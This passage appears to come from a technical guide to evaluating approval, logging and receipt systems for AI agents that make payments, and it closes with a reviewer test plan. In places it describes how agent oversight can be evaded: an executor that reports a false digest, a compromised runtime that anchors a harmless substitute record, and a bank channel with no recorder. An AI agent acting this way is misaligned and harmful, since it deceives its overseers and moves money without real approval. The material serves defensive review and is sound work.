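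A hosted gateway belongs in the middle class, but a hosted approval service belongs in the weakest if the executor can ignore its answer, however strong its signatures are. The draft requires products to state their class in every receipt and forbids marketing that implies a stronger one. However, Schrock acknowledges that the reference software doesn't yet write the class into receipts, so a reviewer has to determine the class by testing.

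### What remote attestation adds

A vendor without the credential can get better evidence about the customer's machine through *remote attestation*, in which a computer proves to another what software it is running. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, also known as RFC 9334, describe the roles involved. Applied to a local executor, the process could look like this:

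1. The approval service sends the customer's machine a fresh nonce.
2. A protected part of the machine, such as a security chip together with the software that feeds it data, measures the executor by computing digests of its code and settings.
3. The protected part signs the measurements and the nonce with a key that the hardware's manufacturer vouches for.
4. A *verifier* checks the signature and compares the measurements with a list of accepted values.
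5. The service uses the verifier's result to decide whether to trust the machine.

This would detect the modified executor in the example if the measurement covered the changed code. A report from the original executor is stronger evidence because the reviewer can read that executor's code and confirm that it recomputes the digest before paying.

To rely on the result, the service has to trust the manufacturer, the verifier and whoever supplies the accepted values. An attacker who steals the signing key can forge the evidence. Birkholz and colleagues note that physical possession of a machine makes a number of attacks possible. Here the customer has that possession and may also be the party the evidence is supposed to guard against.

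Attestation evidence can also be out of date. The machine's state can change immediately after it produces the evidence, and a measurement taken at startup may be weeks old when the chip signs it. The nonce shows that the signature is recent, but not that the measurement is. Attestation therefore has the same race between check and use as approvals, and requesting evidence more often shortens the window without eliminating it.

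Even perfect evidence covers only what the protected part measured. An accepted executor may still contain a bug, and another program, on this machine or a different one, may have its own copy of the bank key. Measuring the software that draws the approval card doesn't show that the approver read the card or that nothing else was drawing over it.

Attestation is most useful when something depends on the result. RFC 9334 describes a manufacturer that releases a decryption key only to a device that passes the check. Similarly, a vendor could release a bank token separately for each payment, and only to an executor that has just passed. The executor would then hold the token only briefly, but an attacker who takes control of it after the check could still use the token.

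The customer can also ask the vendor to attest its hosted gateway. Attestation gives the customer some assurance about which code handles its payments, but only if someone independent of the vendor has reviewed that code and published its expected measurements.

### Guessing a payment from its digest

An approval service that receives only the SHA-256 digest of a payment can still identify the payment if there are few enough possibilities to try. If a company has 500 suppliers and pays whole-euro amounts up to 10,000, there are 500 × 10,000 = 5,000,000 possible payments. The vendor can compute the digest of each one and look for a match. At a million guesses a second, which a laptop can manage, trying them all takes five seconds. Vendors often present digests as a privacy feature because nobody can reverse SHA-256, but this method doesn't require reversing it.

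Other fields do little to prevent the search, because the vendor usually receives the requester and the session with the request. If the vendor knows the issue time only to within a minute and the expiry always comes 15 minutes later, it has 60 times as many candidates to try, and the search takes five minutes.

The guesser needs a list of suppliers, which an approval vendor can often get from invoices, support tickets or an earlier version of the product. Some fields can be guessed without a list. OpenWallet Foundation Labs' *selective disclosure mechanics* gives the example of an age between 18 and 100, which has 83 possible values.

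The remedy is to add a secret random value, called a *salt*, to the descriptor before hashing it:

```text
plain    SHA-256(canonical({amount, supplier, ...}))
salted   SHA-256(canonical({amount, supplier, ..., salt}))
```

With a random 128-bit salt, the vendor would have to try 2^128 values for each candidate payment. At a billion guesses a second, that would take about 10^22 years. The host should create a new salt for every action, because a leaked salt would expose every action that used it.

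The descriptor's nonce works as a salt only if the vendor never receives it. A hosted approval service usually creates the nonce or checks it for reuse, so the product needs a separate salt.

The customer then has to keep the salt with the descriptor for as long as anyone may need to check the approval. The executor needs the salt to recompute the digest before paying. The approver's device also needs it if the device checks that the card matches the digest before signing. An auditor needs both the descriptor and the salt to confirm what someone approved. If the customer loses them, the vendor can't recover them because it has only the digest.

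A customer can't choose a new salt that makes the digest match a different payment, since finding one is as hard as breaking the hash function. But a customer that doesn't want to reveal a payment can claim to have lost the salt. An auditor should count an approval without its salt as unproven and ask for the bank's record instead.

Using a separate salt for each field of the descriptor lets the customer show an auditor the amount while keeping the supplier hidden, because with a single salt it would have to reveal the whole descriptor or nothing. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (RFC 9901; Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025) uses this method for signed identity data. In *SD-JWT* (2025), an earlier draft of the standard, the holder sends the salt with each value it discloses, and the recipient checks that the resulting digest appears in the signed data.

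Schrock allows salted digests for sensitive fields too, if the executor can recompute them. In the draft's wire transfer example, the beneficiary's account appears only as a digest, but the receipt contains the amount in plain text. A reviewer should therefore check field by field what each recipient of a receipt can read.

A vendor that receives only salted digests can't draw a trusted card, enforce a spending limit or notice an unusual supplier, so the customer has to do all of that locally. If approvers read the card on the vendor's web page, the vendor controls the page's code and could get the content even if it says the product works from digests.

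### Metadata and telemetry

Even with a salt, the vendor can see when each request arrived, who made it, who answered, how long the answer took and whether the executor reported success. A pattern such as forty requests to the finance director in one evening reveals something about the company, even though the vendor can't see the amounts.

A public log can expose the same kind of information to everyone. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes Sello, a receipt protocol in which the service that receives an agent's call encrypts the details so that only the agent's owner can read them. But each log entry also has a readable header that includes the service's key identifier and a digest of the agent's access token. The digest is the same for every call made with that token, so anyone could count the calls and see which services the agent used.

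Telemetry can expose the details of a tool call even when the approval vendor receives only a digest. Figuera notes that monitoring platforms such as LangSmith, Langfuse and Helicone collect traces from inside the agent's process. If a trace contains the full tool call, the monitoring vendor, which may also be the approval vendor, receives the supplier and the amount.

Error reports, crash dumps, usage statistics and support bundles can leak the same data. The reviewer should find out what a fresh installation sends by default, whether an administrator can turn each stream off for all users, and whether an update turns it on again. A privacy setting that covers usage statistics may not cover crash reports, which can contain whatever was in memory.

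Free text in receipts is a particular risk because receipts can last for years. Schrock warns that an agent's stated reason for a request may contain details of the other party, internal findings or pieces of a prompt, and recommends naming the rule that triggered the request instead. Attestation evidence also needs care because an attacker can use a list of exact software versions to work out which known flaws to try.

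### Records that detect alteration but not omission

A vendor's log is often *chained*, meaning each entry includes a digest of the entry before it. If someone edits an entry, the digest in the next entry no longer matches. But someone who controls the whole log can edit an entry and recompute every digest after it. Signatures don't prevent this if the same person controls the signing key.

In *anchoring*, the vendor regularly sends the chain's latest digest to an outside party, such as a timestamping service or a public log. If the chain is later rewritten, it no longer matches that digest. A *Merkle tree* combines many digests into one, so a single anchored value can cover thousands of entries, with a short proof for each. Brömme points out that a log run by the same operator may make tampering visible but still requires trust in that operator, so the anchor has to be outside the operator's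 control.

An anchor proves that a record existed no later than a certain time and hasn't changed since, but not that the record is true. A compromised agent runtime could suppress the real event and anchor a harmless substitute, which would continue to pass verification despite being false.

| What goes wrong | Does a chained log reveal it? | With outside anchoring? | By comparison with the bank's ledger? |
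|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits one old entry | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the payment details changed |
| The log's operator rewrites the whole chain | No | Yes, for entries already anchored | Yes, if the payment details changed |
| The operator drops the newest entries | No | Only if it had anchored them | Yes, for payments that ran |
| The tool never records a payment | No | No | Yes |
| The tool records a payment that never happened | No | No | Yes |
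| The tool records an approval that nobody gave | No | No | No, this needs the approver's signature |

Numbering log entries can reveal some omissions. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for recording what agents do, places independent recorders at five points, including tool calls and memory writes. Each recorder numbers its entries, so a missing entry leaves a gap in the sequence, such as 41 followed by 43. If the agent reaches a bank through a channel that has no recorder, the action gets no number and leaves no gap. TYPO3's rule against running a write before saving its approval has the same limit.

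As a last resort, an auditor can use a record that neither the agent nor the vendor writes. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates this with an invented case in which a firm says that a person approves every external email. The auditor narrows the claim to emails with attachments in March, then compares the agent's log, the log of the server that grants permissions, and the mail gateway's delivery log.

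For one email, the logs of the agent, the server and the gateway agree. For another, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window and the gateway delivered the email, but the server's log, which is complete for that hour, has no matching permission. This case contradicts the firm's claim that every email delivered in March had permission. For a third, the server's log for the hour is missing, so the auditor can't tell whether the email had permission. To support the claim, the auditor would need a complete gateway log and a matching permission for every March delivery.

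For payments, the bank's ledger serves the same purpose as the mail gateway. Each approval has to be checked against the ledger and each payment against the approvals, because the first check alone would miss a payment made without an approval. The ledger must also cover every account the agent could have used.

Sello would make such outside records more portable by having the receiving service, such as the bank, sign a receipt for each call. Most of the other receipt systems that Figuera reviews put the signing key with the agent, its platform or a gateway that the operator runs. But services have to choose to issue Sello's receipts, and Figuera concedes that none has a reason to do so yet, so a bank statement is the more realistic choice for now. A service that colludes with the operator could also leave some receipts out.

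Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to support automatic logging but, as Zhao observes, doesn't specify which records would prove a particular claim. The duties apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

### What an authorization receipt proves

Schrock's draft is one of the more complete attempts at an approval record that outsiders can check. A receipt contains the action, its approvers' signatures, a statement that the executor used up the approval, and proof that a log includes the receipt. Each signature covers the action's digest, the policy version, the intended recipient, a nonce and an expiry time. Anyone who has independently obtained the right public keys can check all this offline. The draft therefore allows only signatures in that check, not keyed message authentication codes.

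According to the draft, an offline receipt doesn't rule out that a different executor used the same approval. If two payment servers with separate lists of used approvals both pay supplier 17, an auditor who checks one server's receipt finds nothing wrong with it, because the evidence of the second payment is on the other server. A valid receipt also doesn't prove that the bank carried out the payment.

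An offline check can show that a receipt is authentic but not that it is current. If the company revoked the approver's key an hour after the payment, the receipt would still pass the check. Schrock forbids products from describing such a receipt as "currently valid".

If approvers hold their own keys, the operator of the approval service can't forge their signatures, but it can still get an approval that nobody meant to give by showing a misleading card or registering its own key under an approver's name. The draft therefore requires the customer's organisation to control the list of approvers' keys, or at least to countersign each new entry. For high-value payments, it also requires a second display that the operator doesn't control. In older products, where the operator signs on the approver's behalf, the receipt is evidence only of what the operator claims.

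A dishonest log operator could also show the customer and the auditor different histories. Each history would pass every check, and the two parties would discover the conflict only by comparing them. Outside *witnesses* can reduce this risk by signing the log's latest digest after confirming that it extends the one they signed before. Several witnesses under one company's control count as one. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues) sets out a general standard for logs of signed statements. Such logs could hold these receipts, but the standard doesn't cover checking whether their contents are true.

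The proposal is still a draft, and most of its tests come from its own project. Its three reference verifiers are in the same code repository. One separately written verifier passed 164 test cases in July 2026, but the test set has grown since.

Developers who use a standard agent framework start with much less. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes and found no approval record that a third party could verify in any of them. The runtimes store approvals as unsigned flags in the saved state of a run, where "approved: true" looks the same whoever wrote it. The finding is based on reading the runtimes' interfaces, not on an experiment, and a company can add signatures itself. But a vendor that builds on one of these runtimes and advertises "provable approvals" should be able to show what it added to make them verifiable.

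### Tests

The reviewer should first rewrite each of the vendor's claims so that evidence can confirm or refute it. Zhao recommends specifying in advance the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether the claim holds. "Every payment is verified" might become "every payment from the test account this week matches one approval signed beforehand, according to the mock bank's ledger".

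1. **Captured traffic.** Install the product with its default settings on a machine whose encrypted traffic the reviewer can read. Put unique marker words in the supplier's name, the payment reference and the agent's explanation, then approve one payment, refuse one and crash the agent during a third. The product passes if everything it sends appears in the vendor's documentation, and no marker leaves the machine in a product that promises to send only digests. Search compressed and encoded data as well.

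2. **Telemetry settings.** Turn off every optional data stream, repeat the first test, then install an update and repeat it again. The product passes if the streams stay off. If it refuses to run on the monitored machine, ask the vendor for a test build, and report the claim as unverified if there isn't one.

3. **Guessing.** Give a colleague a digest, everything else that the vendor receives, and a list of 500 test suppliers. Have them try every whole-euro amount up to 10,000. To confirm that the search works, repeat it with the salt included. The product passes if only the second search finds the payment.

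4. **Disconnected service.** Block the vendor's servers and request a payment through the product, then try to pay directly with every credential on the local machine. Next, approve a payment and block the servers just before it runs. The product passes as an enforcer if no unapproved payment reaches the mock bank. If one does, the vendor may claim only to record approvals. An approved payment may still run if the documentation permits it, as long as its report arrives once the connection returns.

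5. **False local report.** In the test environment, change the executor so that it pays supplier 18 and reports the digest approved for supplier 17. The product passes if it detects the difference or labels the result as a report from the customer's machine. A dashboard that shows the payment as "verified" fails.

6. **Independent record.** Make ten payments through the product and one directly from the test account without telling it, and have it record a twelfth that never reaches the bank. Compare its records with the bank's ledger in both directions. The vendor's completeness claim passes only if its own process finds both discrepancies. A reviewer who finds them by hand has shown that the ledger is useful, and nothing about the product.

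7. **Attestation.** If the vendor relies on it, change one line of the executor, send evidence from the day before, and move valid evidence to another machine. The product passes if it refuses all three. Then change the executor just after a successful check and measure how long the service continues to trust it. That time must be within the limit that the vendor states.

8. **Altered records.** On a copy of the log, edit an old entry, remove the newest ones, and rebuild the whole chain with the operator's test keys. The product passes if an outsider with only the published anchors can detect the first and third changes, and the second for every entry already anchored. Have two people fetch the latest anchor through different accounts and confirm that they get the same one.

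9. **Receipts without the vendor.** Give an outsider a receipt and the public keys, obtained directly from the customer, and switch off the vendor's service. The receipt passes if the outsider can confirm the exact payment and the approver's key, and a change to any field causes a refusal. Then use one approval on two executors that don't share records. If both pay, the report should say that the receipt doesn't show single use across the company.
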